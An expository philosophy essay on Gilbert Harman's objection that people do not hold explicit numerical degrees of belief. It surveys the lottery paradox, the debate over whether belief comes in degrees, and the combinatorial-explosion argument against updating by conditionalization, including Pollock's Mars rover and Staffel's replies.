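# Harman's objection that people lack explicit numerical degrees of belief

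## What did Harman deny, and what did he accept?

Someone who walks to the corner shop at six in the evening normally believes that it is open, but she has probably never put a number on how likely that is. Some philosophers hold that she either has the belief or lacks it. Others hold that she has some degree of confidence, perhaps 0.93, which rises and falls with her evidence, and that plain talk of belief is a rough way of describing it. In *Change in View* (1986), the Princeton philosopher Gilbert Harman took the all-or-nothing side, at least for the beliefs that people reason with. His best-known argument on the matter is that a mind that kept probabilities for its beliefs and revised them by the standard rule would have to store impossibly many numbers.

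### Belief, degree of belief and probability

A belief is an attitude to a proposition, which is something that can be true or false, such as that the shop is open. In *Can there be reasoning with degrees of belief?*, Staffel (2012) separates two such attitudes by the way people talk about them. "She believes that the shop is open" ascribes an outright, all-or-nothing belief. "She is fairly confident that it is open", or "more confident that it is open than that it has milk", ascribes a degree of belief, which philosophers also call a credence. They usually model it with a number from 0 (certain that the proposition is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Staffel adds that one can use such a model without supposing that the numbers are in the person's mind. The person may only rank propositions by confidence. Wedgwood (2012) describes levels of confidence as an ordering of propositions,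 possibly with gaps. For example, someone may be more confident that 1 + 1 = 2 than that Dushanbe is the capital of Tajikistan, but that comparison doesn't give a number for either.

Degrees of belief count as probabilities when they meet a few conditions. None falls below 0 or above 1, whatever is certain gets 1, and the degrees for alternatives that exclude one another add up. Staffel's example is a race between four horses called Aristotle, Bacon, Confucius and Descartes. A spectator gives them chances of 0.4, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.15, which come to 1 because exactly one of them will win. Then she learns from a trustworthy source that Aristotle will not win. The standard rule for what she should do next is conditionalization: on learning E, her new probability for P should equal her old probability for P given E, which is the old probability of P and E together, divided by the old probability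 of E. For Bacon this gives

new P(Bacon wins) = old P(Bacon wins and Aristotle does not) / old P(Aristotle does not win) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5.

The same division gives Confucius and Descartes 0.25 each, and Aristotle drops to 0. The calculation uses the probability that Bacon wins and Aristotle does not. In a horse race, this is just the probability that Bacon wins, since a win for Bacon rules out a win for Aristotle. Most propositions do not exclude one another in this way, and Harman's argument from memory depends on the number of combinations that a mind would then have to cover.

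A person can also have an all-or-nothing belief about a probability. Someone who has examined a coin, for example, may believe that the probability of heads is one half. Staffel warns against confusing this belief with a degree of belief of 0.5 that the coin will land heads. A person can have one without the other. A shopper may be quite confident that the shop is open but have no settled opinion about the probability that it is, whether "probability" means a frequency, an objective chance or the support her evidence gives.

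### A theory of changing one's mind

Harman's book is about reasoning, which he understood as the revision of beliefs and intentions. Feldman (1989), reviewing it for the *Philosophical Review*, describes seven chapters mainly on reasoned change in belief and two on reasoned change in intention. Harman sought "principles of revision", which concern the actual changes a person should make in her view. He distinguished these from maxims of reflection such as "consider all relevant evidence", which apply before any revision.

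Logic does not supply such principles, as Harman had argued two years earlier in *Logic and Reasoning* (1984). Suppose the shopper believes that if the lights are on the shop is open, and she sees that the lights are on. These beliefs imply that the shop is open, but she finds the door locked, with a notice saying "closed". She can't consistently accept all of this, but logic doesn't determine whether she should give up the conditional, distrust her eyes or conclude that the notice is out of date. Sometimes the right response to an implication is to drop a premise. Even when the conclusion is acceptable, there may be no point in adding it to her beliefs because, in Harman's words, "The mind is finite." Someone who memorized every logical consequence of her beliefs would waste her time and leave no room in her memory for anything else.

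That concern with limited room runs through the rules of Harman's 1986 book, as Feldman lists them. People should not clutter their minds with trivialities, and should add a belief only if they are interested in whether it is true. They should try to avoid beliefs that are immediately inconsistent or that they recognise as inconsistent, and should not give up a belief they could rationally reinstate at once. When these rules force a revision, people should make the smallest change that will do. Harman measured the size of a change by counting the explicit beliefs added and the old ones dropped, which makes sense only if each belief is either present or absent. If the locked door merely lowered the shopper's confidence in forty propositions by a few hundredths each, she would have added and dropped no beliefs, and Harman would have needed another measure. So his theory relies on the assumption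 that belief is all-or-nothing, apart from the argument about memory.

### Explicit and implicit belief

The assumption covers only explicit beliefs. On page 13 of the book, in a passage Staffel quotes, Harman says that a person believes something explicitly if the belief involves "an explicit mental representation whose content is the content of that belief". A person believes something implicitly if she does not believe it explicitly but could, for example, easily infer it from her explicit beliefs. In Staffel's example, someone who explicitly believes that she has exactly two siblings also believes, in a sense, that she does not have 12,546 of them, and that she does not have 12,547. It would be odd to suppose that her mind represents each of these separately, since she can infer them from her explicit belief.

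In *Is There Mental Representation?*, Harman points out that almost everyone believes that 104 + 3 = 107, yet few people have that sum stored in their minds. They count as believing it because they would give the answer at once, without laborious calculation. In *Logic and Reasoning*, he concludes that a person can implicitly believe indefinitely many things "with room to spare", but that there is a limit to what she can believe explicitly. He holds that principles of inference are principles for revising explicit beliefs.

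A belief can be explicit in Harman's sense without being conscious. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kai learns that Pluto may lose its status as a planet, then does not think about it for days until a sentence about nine planets in his son's science textbook reminds him. On Harman's picture, Kai's belief could have been explicit all along, stored but not attended to. Staffel notes that psychologists often use "explicit" and "implicit" for something much closer to the difference between conscious and unconscious. Because an unconscious number could still be explicit, pointing out that people are unaware of their probabilities does not refute Harman's thesis, and reporting that they find none when they look inward is not enough to support it.

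For Harman, a belief is explicit if it is a real state of the person that can help cause other beliefs and actions. Staffel accepts that it follows that only explicit attitudes can take part in reasoning. The shopper cannot use the fact that she lacks 12,546 siblings as a premise until she has inferred it, which makes the belief explicit at least for the moment. If degrees of belief were always implicit, they could never serve as premises or conclusions of reasoning.

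Harman uses this framework but has doubts about it. In *Is There Mental Representation?* he wonders whether any beliefs are explicit. Perhaps every belief is like the ordinary person's belief about 104 + 3, an ability to respond suitably without an explicit representation. He is inclined to accept explicit representations because the commonsense account of why people act seems to involve them and he knows of no clearly better account, but he calls the evidence extremely weak. If there are no explicit beliefs, the problem affects all-or-nothing theories of explicit belief as well as theories that assign numerical degrees to it.

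### The denial and its limits

Harman states the thesis modestly in the chapter reprinted as *Change in view* (2008) in an anthology on human inference. He says he has been "supposing" that explicit belief is all-or-nothing for the theory of reasoning. On this view, a person either has a suitable representation in memory or does not, and the principles of reasoning are principles for modifying such representations. He thereby denies that ordinary reasoning consists in adjusting numerical tags attached to beliefs. He does not deny that belief comes in degrees in other ways, and he names two.

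Implicit belief is a matter of degree because inference can be more or less easy. A woman with two siblings can say instantly that she does not have three. She may need a moment to see that the number of her siblings is not the square of a whole number. Some remote consequence might take her an hour to work out, in which case it is doubtful that she believed it beforehand. These degrees measure how easily she can infer a proposition from what she explicitly believes, not how confident she is in it, since she can be equally sure of an easy inference and a harder one once she has thought of both.

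Harman accepted that people hold some explicit beliefs more firmly than others. He also accepted that a person may be only somewhat inclined to believe something, not sure what to believe, or quite confident that something is not so. He guessed that the strength of a belief is a by-product of how all-or-nothing beliefs are connected and of the rules for revising them. An opponent who points out that the shopper is surer of her own name than of the shop's opening hours is therefore not contradicting him.

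Harman's discussion of lotteries suggests that he also allowed all-or-nothing beliefs about probabilities. In the 2008 reprint of *Change in View*, he considers a possible rule on which the fact that something is obviously highly probable, given what one believes, can be a reason to believe it. He tries the rule on Mary, who has entered a state lottery and whose ticket, given everything she believes, is almost sure to lose. He finds that intuitions waver about whether she may conclude that it will lose. If she is justified in believing this, it is hard to see why she bought the ticket, and it seems wrong to say that she knows it will lose. Yet losing seems more probable than many things she may come to know from a newspaper, since newspapers sometimes get important stories wrong. Harman labels the rule hypothetical, and something can be probable given a person's beliefs without that person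 having any belief about its probability. Still, Mary would most naturally apply the rule by noticing that losing is highly probable, and what she notices could be an ordinary explicit belief, which she either has or lacks. Such a belief is consistent with his denial of numerical tags, because the probability is part of what she believes and no number marks how strongly she believes it.

### Three claims in one

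Harman's opposition to numerical degrees of belief combines three claims, and they call for different kinds of evidence:

- People do not store numerical degrees of belief and revise them by conditionalization.
- People could not do so, with the memory and computing power they have.
- People need not do so in order to be rational.

The claim that people do not store such numbers is psychological, and experiments bear on it directly. It could be true even if storing them took few resources, since minds may have had no use for the capacity. Harman explicitly made a different claim, that people could not store them because their resources are limited. In *Logic and Reasoning*, he wrote that finite creatures like us cannot operate probabilistically "except in very special cases". He did not list those cases there, but the race with four horses is presumably one, since it involves few numbers.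 He was objecting to probability as a general method for a whole mind, so a few people reasoning well about dice or cards would not count against his claim.

Harman's claim that people need not have numerical degrees of belief is about rationality. It follows from his claim that they cannot have them, if nobody can have a duty to do what she is unable to do. But Harman also argued in the same article that practical aims favour conclusions about means to one's ends, that a person must keep her overall view coherent, and that inference for creatures like us is always in a sense inference to the best explanation. These considerations would still apply if storing the probabilities became easy. A defender of degrees of belief may grant that nobody has explicit numbers and still treat the probability rules as the standard that an ideal reasoner would meet.

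The book doesn't clearly separate these claims, partly because of the kind of theory Harman was offering. Feldman quotes him as saying that it is "hard to say" whether the theory is normative, about how people ought to reason, or descriptive, about how they do, because he thought the two were closely related. To Feldman, the view "seems primarily normative", with rules that Harman clearly designed around human limitations. But Feldman complains that Harman never makes clear what goal the "oughts" serve. A politician might have reason to bring his opinions into line with the electorate's, and an employee whose boss rewards trivial beliefs might have reason to acquire many of them, even if they clutter her mind. The goal also matters for numerical belief. If it is accuracy alone, finely graded confidence may be worth the large amount of memory it takes up, but someone who has to decide many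 small matters quickly may do better with a few all-or-nothing beliefs.

Feldman also disputes another of the book's arguments from memory. Harman rejected theories that require people to keep track of their original reasons for each belief, because people generally cannot remember those reasons and would have to abandon most of what they believe. Feldman answers that a person can lose the original reason and have a new one. He no longer knew how he had learned that Mario Cuomo was governor of New York, but he knew that his beliefs about prominent politicians were generally right and that nobody had corrected him on this one lately. Limited memory counts against a theory only if the theory requires people to store the information, and Feldman thought that people could often come up with reasons, at least, when they needed them.

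## Is ordinary belief all-or-nothing?

Harman's argument from memory, if it succeeds, shows that people cannot keep numerical degrees of belief. Ordinary belief could still be a matter of degree, because people might keep track of rough levels of confidence without using numbers. More than a decade before *Change in View*, Harman had argued on other grounds that believing something is different from being highly confident of it. Later philosophers have defended all-or-nothing belief by looking at how people talk about belief and what they use it for.

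### The lottery paradox

If people have some degree of confidence in everything they consider, then when they say they believe something, they might mean that they are certain of it. Harman (1973), in *Thought, Selections*, objects that people could then know only what they are certain of, since knowing something seems to require believing it. Yet people ordinarily think they know many things, and they are surer of some than of others. A more promising answer is that believing something means being confident enough of it, much as being rich means having enough money. Philosophers call this the Lockean thesis, after John Locke. The thesis does not specify how much confidence is enough, but Harman uses a threshold of 0.99.

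In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner, each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing. On the Lockean thesis, a person whose confidence matches these probabilities believes of each ticket that it will lose. Together these beliefs imply that no ticket will win, but she knows that one will. This is the lottery paradox, which Harman credits to the philosopher Henry Kyburg. Raising the threshold does not avoid the contradiction, because a large enough lottery produces it at any threshold below 1.

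Harman thought that people do not ordinarily have explicit numerical degrees of belief. We suppose that a man gives each ticket in a lottery a probability above 0.99 of losing, but we do not suppose that he inconsistently believes of each ticket that it will lose. Harman concluded that belief must be distinct from a high degree of belief.

Harman considered two ways of rescuing a rule that ties belief to probability. One lets a person add each conclusion to her evidence before she draws another. Once she has concluded that ticket 1 will lose, only 999 tickets remain, and each has a slightly better chance of winning. She can continue until 100 tickets remain. Each then has a probability of exactly 0.99 of losing, which does not exceed the threshold, so she stops and avoids the contradiction. But she now believes that the winner is among these 100 tickets, and if she had started from the last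 ticket, she would have believed that it was among a different 100. Harman found this as paradoxical as believing that every ticket will lose.

The other rescue applies the threshold to everything she accepts taken together. The probability that nine particular tickets all lose is 0.991, and adding a tenth lowers it to 0.99, so she may believe that nine tickets will lose but not ten. Harman granted that this avoids the paradox, but objected that it cannot explain why some true and well-supported beliefs are not knowledge. In his example, Mary has excellent evidence that her friend Nogot owns a Ford, and she infers that one of her friends owns a Ford. Nogot has just lost his car to repossession, but another friend, Havit, owns a Ford. Mary's conclusion is therefore true, but it is not knowledge. Harman explained that she reached it through a false intermediate conclusion, that Nogot owns a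 Ford. If high probability were enough, she would not need that step. Her evidence makes it at least as probable that some friend owns a Ford as that Nogot does, so she could infer her conclusion directly from the evidence, all of which is true.

A defender of the probabilistic rule might answer that Mary fails to know because her evidence also supports something false, whether or not she infers it. Harman replied that any evidence makes some false conclusion highly probable, as lotteries show, so on this account nobody would know anything. But his argument depends on his explanation of Mary's case, and someone who explains her ignorance another way can keep the rule.

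Richard Foley, a prominent defender of the Lockean thesis, gives up a different assumption, that rational beliefs must be jointly consistent. He accepts that a person can rationally believe of each lottery ticket that it will lose, and also believe that one will win. The preface paradox, which Silva, in *The Lockean Thesis*, lists with the lottery among the problems for the thesis, can also be used to support Foley's view. Suppose an author has checked every claim in her book but knows that long books contain mistakes. If the book makes 1,000 independent claims, each with a 0.995 probability of being true, the probability that at least one is false is about 0.993. She seems entitled to believe each claim and also that she has made a mistake somewhere, and it is hard to name a claim she ought to withdraw.

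Harman similarly wrote in 1973 that it is "not obviously irrational" to have beliefs one knows to be inconsistent, because a rational man may believe that some of his other beliefs are false. By 1986 he said people should try to avoid beliefs they recognise as inconsistent, but his lottery argument had not relied on that rule. He held that believing all the tickets will lose is paradoxical in a way that admitting to some unidentified error is not.

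Foley's reply has a drawback. With a threshold of 0.99, a person who has three independent beliefs at 0.995 each can combine two of them, since the probability that both are true is just over 0.990, but not all three, since that probability is 0.985. People usually combine their beliefs without checking whether the result still meets the threshold. Someone who believes that the shop is open, that it has milk and that she has enough money on her concludes that she can buy milk. Foley has to say that such conclusions are safe only when the total risk of error is small. That restriction is plausible for an author who makes 1,000 claims, but it seems strange for the shopper.

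A lottery ticket that wins against the odds raises a further difficulty for the Lockean thesis. Williamson (2020), in *Knowledge, Credence, and the Strength of Belief*, describes Lottie, who has one of 10,000 tickets. She knows that its chance of losing is 0.9999 and bets accordingly, but cautiously forms no belief about whether it will lose. Her ticket wins. According to Williamson, Lottie was not mistaken about anything, but she would have been if her high confidence had amounted to a belief that the ticket would lose. A Lockean can reply that she did have a false but perfectly reasonable belief. Intuition doesn't clearly favour either side, and Harman himself later found that intuitions waver about whether the owner of a single ticket may conclude that it will lose.

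A theory can also tie belief to probability without equating it with high confidence. *Are Credences Different from Beliefs?* (Clarke and Staffel, 2022) discusses Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory, on which a person believes something only if her confidence in it would stay high after learning any other proposition she considers probable enough. Suppose the threshold for belief is 0.99 and the threshold for what she might learn is 0.04. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, the probability that the winner is among tickets 1 to 50 is 0.05, which passes the second threshold. If she learned that the winner was among them, the probability that ticket 1 loses would fall from 0.999 to 0.98. She therefore does not believe that ticket 1 will lose, and the same reasoning applies to every other ticket. Leitgeb proved that, with suitable thresholds, the beliefs that pass this test are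 always consistent and whatever follows from them also passes.

Other philosophers identify belief with a credence of 1. Williamson objects with the case of Indira, who knows that a fair coin will be tossed infinitely many times. The probability that tails comes up at least once is 1, but Indira does not rule out a series of all heads. If she ruled it out because its probability is 0, she would have to rule out every other particular series for the same reason, even though she knows that one of them will occur. So even a credence of 1 need not be a belief. The example is remote from ordinary life, and it may count against the usual mathematics of infinite cases as much as against this theory of belief.

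The lottery paradox gives Harman less support than he might have wanted on whether people store probabilities. The man in his 1973 example does not believe that each ticket will lose, but assigns a probability above 0.99 to each loss. He has a degree of belief without the corresponding belief. If the example is accurate, people have both beliefs and degrees of belief, and the two differ.

### Confidence, firmness and belief

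Many philosophers say that belief comes in degrees and illustrate this with differences in confidence, such as being pretty confident that a computer will start but more confident that the sun will rise. Moon (2017), in *Beliefs Do Not Come in Degrees*, accepts the differences in confidence but denies that they are differences in belief. He finds that these philosophers assume confidence and belief are the same thing, which they need to argue for.

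Moon finds some support in grammar for the view that belief is all-or-nothing. We can say that a person has much confidence or little hope that a friend will come, but "I have little belief that she will come" sounds wrong to him. He does not expect this to convince everyone. Scott Sturgeon thinks it is natural to say that John believes something more than Jane does, whereas P. M. S. Hacker says that nobody can believe a thing more than someone else does. People do say that they believe some things more firmly than others, but Moon points out that a deer's mass comes in degrees although the deer does not. Similarly, a belief can be more or less firm even though a person either has it or lacks it.

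Moon distinguishes a belief's firmness, meaning how hard it would be for the person to give it up, from the person's confidence in it. He imagines that Fred reads in a religious text that it will rain on 1 January 3000. Fred believes this with only moderately high confidence because he knows he may have misread the text. Then an angel tells him in a vision that all future evidence on the matter will be misleading. Many years later, Fred has forgotten the vision but still believes out of habit that it will rain, and almost nothing could change his mind. His belief is extremely firm, though he is no more confident of it than at the start.

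Moon agrees that belief has no degrees, but he rejects the quicker argument that it has none because a person either has a belief or doesn't. A lion either has strength or lacks it, yet strength comes in degrees, since one lion can be stronger than another. Likewise, Harman's claim that a person either has or lacks a suitable representation in memory does not by itself rule out the representation being present to a greater or lesser degree.

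Moon argues instead that nothing could serve as the degrees of belief. They could not be all the levels of confidence, because a person can have a little confidence in something without believing it. Nor could they be only the levels above some threshold, as the Lockean thesis suggests, because believing would then be like being a millionaire. A person with $1,000,010 is wealthier than a person with $1,000,005, but not more of a millionaire. Moon generalises from such cases to what he calls the Anti-Threshold Condition, which says that if a property comes in degrees, having it to one of only some of those degrees does not itself come in degrees. The Lockean thesis, which Harman rejected, therefore also makes belief all-or-nothing in Moon's sense, since a person's confidence is either above the threshold or not.

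Roger Clarke doubts the condition. He points out that being parched is being thirsty to a high degree, yet one person can be more parched than another. Clarke concedes that Moon could paraphrase this as saying that both are parched and one is thirstier, but he sees no need to. Moon also noted that Billy can be taller than Sandy when neither is tall, and took this to show that "taller" compares heights, not amounts of tallness. Clarke answers that other adjectives work differently, since a floor that is wetter than the countertop must be wet.

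Clarke agrees with Moon about firmness. Some marriages are stronger than others, but the law still treats a couple as either married or not. Clarke then imagines a country that reforms its law to recognise degrees of marriage, with rights and duties to match, and counts traditional marriage as the highest degree. He thinks that in the 1920s and 1930s Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti similarly extended the ordinary all-or-nothing notion of belief, which links belief to action, to people who are uncertain and act accordingly. On this view "degree of belief" is a technical term, so ordinary usage can't show that it refers to nothing. Moon himself says that his thesis does not threaten philosophers who define the term for their own purposes.

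John Hawthorne, Daniel Rothschild and Levi Spectre have challenged the assumption that "believe" ordinarily means something as strong as settled conviction. Williamson reports their point that it is natural to say "Mary believes it's raining, but she's not sure." A football fan who is asked at the start of a season which team she believes will win the league can name the most likely winner, even if she gives that team less than an even chance. If they are right, the owner of a lottery ticket can truthfully say that she believes it will lose, and ordinary speech supports Harman's judgement about the lottery less than he supposed. Williamson answers that context matters, since a preacher who tells his congregation that they must believe Jesus can save them is not just asking them to think it likely. Neither side's examples show that belief in the weak sense comes in degrees, since the football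 fan either believes that the team she names will win or doesn't.

Even if Moon is right that beliefs do not come in degrees, Harman still needs a separate argument against numerical tags. Moon mentions that his conclusion follows easily if beliefs are concrete representations in the brain, because concrete things such as trees do not come in degrees. Harman's explicit beliefs are representations of this kind. But a tree has a height, and a representation that the shop is open could likewise have a number attached to it. The belief would be all-or-nothing, and the mind would also store how confident the person was.

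### Treating a question as settled

The way people use their beliefs is a better reason to think that they have outright beliefs. The shopper who believes that the shop is open stops wondering about it and plans the rest of her evening accordingly. In *Change in View*, Harman connected this with what he called full acceptance, which means treating a question as closed and using the conclusion as a starting point for further thinking.

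Richard Holton, whom Williamson cites among the philosophers who doubt that credences are psychologically real, develops the idea by comparing belief with intention. He follows Michael Bratman in treating an intention as a fixed point around which a person can make other plans. Holton describes two families. One stays in touch by phone all day and keeps changing its arrangements, while the other agrees on a plan at breakfast and sticks to it. The first can arrange a meeting at the last minute, but its members often lose track of what they are supposed to be doing. The second is less flexible but gets confused less often.

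Holton then imagines creatures that treat every question of fact as the first family treats its plans. They never settle on a belief, and may give four incompatible outcomes a credence of 0.25 each. They would be very adaptable, but unless they had enormous powers of memory and reasoning, the uncertainties would overwhelm them. For example, if the shopper leaves five independent yes-or-no questions open, about the shop, the weather and so on, she has 32 combinations of answers to prepare for, but settling three of the questions reduces that to four.

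Beliefs also have to last to be useful for planning. Someone who has read a stack of reviews and chosen a restaurant should not reopen the matter because of one more review, though she should if she hears of a fire in the kitchen. Holton says that with belief, too, it should take stronger evidence to reopen a question than would have mattered before the person settled it. He does not think that people choose their beliefs for this practical benefit. He supposes that evolution has given them a tendency to settle questions, which also leads them to form beliefs about matters that will never affect their plans.

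Outright belief also simplifies inference. Suppose the shopper learns from one source that either the grocer or the baker is open, and from another that the baker is closed. If she believes both outright, she can conclude from them alone that the grocer is open. Now suppose she has only probabilities, 0.8 for each piece of information. Williamson points out that in a case of this form the probability of the conclusion can be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8. It is 0.6 if the two shops are never open together, and 0.8 if the grocer is open whenever the baker is. To get a single figure, she also needs the probability that both are open.

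Because outright belief is useful, some philosophers define it by its role in reasoning. In *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment*, Ross and Schroeder (2011) compare this approach with the view that belief is a credence above a threshold that shifts with the practical situation. They prefer their "reasoning disposition account", on which believing something involves, roughly, a tendency to treat it as true in one's reasoning. Someone can be highly confident of something without having this tendency. For example, Lottie is almost certain that her lottery ticket will lose, but she reasons from the premise that its chance of losing is 0.9999, not from the premise that it will lose.

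None of this requires that people lack degrees of belief. Williamson gives the example of a juror who raises her probability that the accused is guilty as evidence comes in, but doesn't form a belief in his guilt until she has heard the closing arguments. If this description is accurate, she tracks the evidence with one attitude and withholds the other until she is ready to settle the question. In her exchange with Clarke, Staffel likewise distinguishes treating something as true from treating it as more or less likely. She regards both attitudes as kinds of belief and thinks it fairly obvious that only the second has degrees. A person cannot take both attitudes toward the same proposition at the same time, because treating it as true excludes treating it as uncertain, but she can take them at different times or toward different propositions.

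Williamson acknowledges that the tendency to rely on something also varies in strength. The shopper may set out for milk without checking whether the shop is open, but phone ahead if a sick friend urgently needs something from it. Since her reliance depends on what is at stake, a theory that defines belief by reliance has to say how much reliance is enough, and Williamson lets that standard vary with context. His degrees of reliance are not credences, because Lottie may have a credence of 0.9999 that her ticket will lose and still be entirely unwilling to rely on its losing. But degrees of reliance make the line between having a belief and lacking it less sharp than it is in Harman's picture, where a representation is either in memory or not.

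Holton takes a harder line than Staffel or Williamson. He agrees that people cannot always settle a question, and says that they then have a partial belief, meaning that they treat both answers as live possibilities. The shopper who has heard that the owner is ill may plan both for the shop being open and for it being closed, without regarding either as more likely. Holton does not count this as a credence, because it involves no number or even a ranking. He also argues that no fixed probability threshold could determine which possibilities are live. If every possibility below 0.01 were excluded, two incompatible possibilities at 0.006 each would be excluded, but the possibility that one or the other is true, at 0.012, would not.

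Holton's partial beliefs would let Harman explain how people cope with uncertainty without storing probabilities. But the usefulness of settling questions is not enough to show that people have only partial beliefs about the questions they leave open. Holton relies for that claim on the load that credences would place on memory and reasoning, and on psychological evidence that people handle probabilities badly.

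## Why would explicit probabilities overwhelm a mind?

On pages 25 and 26 of *Change in View*, Harman supposed, for the sake of argument, that people have explicit degrees of belief. He asked whether people could reason with them and tried to work out how great the burden would be.

### Counting the combinations

To apply conditionalization when she learns E, a person needs a probability for P and E together, and so a different conjunction for each thing she might learn. Harman wrote, in a passage that Staffel quotes, that being prepared for all of them leads to a "combinatorial explosion". His argument runs as follows:

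1. Someone who reasons with degrees of belief has to revise them by conditionalization.
2. To be prepared for this, she must already have stored a probability for each proposition she may want to revise, in conjunction with each combination of evidence she may receive.
3. The number of these conjunctions grows exponentially with the number of possible pieces of evidence.
4. No human mind can store that many probabilities.
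5. Therefore people do not reason with explicit degrees of belief.

Suppose the shopper wants to be ready to revise her probability that the corner shop is open. If the only relevant evidence is whether the lights are on, she has two cases to cover. If a delivery van outside would also matter, she has four, since the lights may be on or off with or without the van. Each further piece of evidence doubles the number. With ten pieces there are 2^10 = 1,024 combinations, and for each one she needs the probability that it holds and the shop is open. This is Harman's figure of "over a thousand" for each proposition a person wants to update.

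She also needs the probability of each combination of evidence by itself, since the rule divides by it. These 1,024 probabilities add up to 1, so she can store 1,023 and work out the last, which brings the total to 2,047. The joint distribution over all eleven propositions (that the shop is open, plus the ten pieces of evidence) gives the same total. It covers 2^11 = 2,048 combinations, and the last probability again follows from the rest.

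She can recover anything else she needs from this table, because the credence in a proposition is the sum of the credences in the possibilities it contains (*Bayesian Epistemology*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). If she learns only that the lights are on, she can find the probability that they are on and the shop is open by adding up 512 entries. She could avoid the addition by also storing an answer for every state of partial information. But each piece of evidence could then be true, false or still unknown, so she would need 3^10 = 59,049 entries for the shop alone, which makes Harman's thousand a modest count.

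Storing conditional probabilities directly, such as the probability that the shop is open given that the lights are on, would not help much either, because she would still need one for each of the 1,024 combinations.

The number of probabilities needed grows much larger when propositions can be evidence for one another, as they often are in ordinary life. Whether the lights are on is evidence about whether the shop is open, and vice versa. To be prepared for any evidence, a mind would need the joint distribution over all its propositions.

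| Propositions | Probabilities to store |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3 |
| 11 | 2,047 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 |
| 31 | 2,147,483,647 |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10^30 |
| 300 | about 2 × 10^90 |

Someone who memorized one probability a second, day and night, would need 68 years to learn the full table for 31 propositions and 136 years for 32. In *Harman's Hardness Arguments*, Millgram (1991) distinguishes problems that are hard in practice, which a bigger and faster computer could solve, from problems that are hard in principle. Even a computer the size of the known universe, with a circuit for every particle, might not finish a problem of the second kind between the Big Bang and the heat death of the universe. A full table of probabilities is hard in principle, because a mind with twice the memory could cover only one more proposition.

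### Uncertain evidence

Conditionalization applies when a person becomes certain of her evidence, and often she doesn't. Suppose the shopper looks down a foggy street and thinks she can make out a lit window. Her probability that the lights are on rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher who worked on probability and decision, proposed a rule for such cases. It takes the probability that the shop is open if the lights are on, and the probability that it is open if they are off, and averages them using the new probabilities of the two cases:

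new P(open) = P(open given lights on) × new P(lights on) + P(open given lights off) × new P(lights off).

Suppose a glimpse of a shop raises someone's probability that its lights are on from 0.5 to 0.8. If she thinks the shop is 0.95 likely to be open when the lights are on and 0.1 likely when they are off, Jeffrey's rule raises her probability that it is open from 0.525 to 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.78. The rule assumes that the glimpse doesn't change the 0.95 and the 0.1, which reflect what she thinks the lights indicate. If she became certain that the lights were on, the second product would be zero and the rule would give the same answer as conditionalization.

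Millgram reports that Harman relied on Jeffrey's treatment of uncertain evidence. As Millgram reads Jeffrey's equation, a person with n beliefs would have to perform 2^n additions to find the new probability of just one proposition. The sum has four terms for two uncertain pieces of evidence and 1,024 for ten. The time she needs therefore grows exponentially, as does the memory, because she also needs the probability of each of the 2^n combinations and the probability of the proposition given each. If she were certain of all ten pieces of evidence, she could look up two numbers and divide one by the other. Because she is uncertain, she must decide how her experience has changed the probability of every combination and then compute the whole sum.

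### Pollock's rover

The same explosion affects the design of robots. In *The Need for an Epistemology*, Pollock imagines a Mars rover that must get back to its lander before dark across unfamiliar ground with patches of quicksand. Its designers might store a probability for each state of its surroundings given each pattern of sensor input. Pollock considers a crude camera with only 100 pixels in three colours, which makes 300 variables. If each can be on or off and all are relevant, the rover needs 2^300 probabilities, or roughly 10^90. That is a trillion times the number of elementary particles in the universe, which he cites as an estimated 10^78. Planning a route raises the same problem, since he finds it hard to imagine a realistic environment with fewer than 300 relevant variables.

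Harman counts the probabilities a person must hold to be ready to revise her beliefs. Pollock sets aside his doubts about conditionalization and counts the probabilities in a complete distribution, however the person arrived at it. His argument therefore works even against someone who proposes a different rule for revision. But it applies only to an agent with a probability for every complete combination, and a person might have degrees of belief in a few thousand separate propositions without having such a distribution.

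Pollock says that agents know some probabilities, but that their knowledge is "thin", meaning that the probabilities they don't know outnumber the ones they do by orders of magnitude. They must acquire more as they need them, and they fill the gaps with defeasible reasoning, drawing conclusions that later information may overturn. For example, the rover would normally accept that a patch of sand is as red as it looks, but not if the setting sun might be colouring it. Harman could accept most of this, because his theory allows for all-or-nothing beliefs about probabilities, and knowing that red sand is probably soft can be one of them.

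Pollock also describes a problem that people solve easily, though no mind could hold its full table. Half of 300 blocks are greasy, but nobody knows which. Each block has a button that costs $2 to press and makes a robot arm try to remove that block. The arm always succeeds with a clean block and succeeds one time in ten with a greasy one, and each block removed earns $100. The player has 300 turns and may pay $1 between turns to see which blocks are left. There are about 10^89 ways for half the blocks to be greasy, yet everyone Pollock asked immediately gave the best plan, which is to press each button once and never look.

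A few numbers are enough to show why the plan is best. Even a block that is certainly greasy brings in $10 on average for a $2 press, so every block is worth one try. A block that stayed on the table must be greasy, so a second try at it can't be worth more than a first try at another. Looking could therefore never improve the plan. People may not go through these steps, but the steps require no probabilities for combinations of blocks.

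### Producing probabilities on the spot

Pollock's suggestion that agents acquire probabilities as they need them is also the basis of Staffel's main reply to Harman. She asks why a person must be prepared for evidence before it arrives. In her example of a four-horse race, the spectator may never have considered what to think if one horse, Aristotle, were certain to lose. On learning that he is, the spectator can see that the other three horses' probabilities total 0.6 and divide each by 0.6 so that they add up to 1. Staffel finds it implausible that the spectator already had, or needed, the relevant conditional probabilities.

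The advantage is greater with more horses. In a race with 20 horses, there are more than a million possible reports about which are out of the running, and the spectator can respond to any of them by rescaling the same 20 numbers.

But rescaling works only because two horses can't both win the race, and ordinary propositions rarely exclude one another in this way. Suppose the shopper gives a probability of 0.8 to the shop being open and 0.7 to the lights being on. The probability of both may then be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7. If she learns that the lights are on, her new probability that the shop is open could be anywhere from about 0.71 to 1, and she can't work out which value to choose from her two original numbers alone. Harman could therefore set the horse race aside as one of his special cases.

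Staffel's other racing example avoids this objection. On lap 34 of a Formula 1 race, a spectator is 0.8 confident that Jenson Button, who is running second, will finish second. When she hears his team warn him that he must slow down or run out of fuel, her confidence drops to 0.05. Her earlier probabilities for the finishing order did not determine this figure, and she had presumably never asked herself how Button would do if he ran short of fuel from lap 34 onwards. To be prepared in Harman's sense, she would have needed an answer to that question and to similar ones about every other driver and every problem that might arise.

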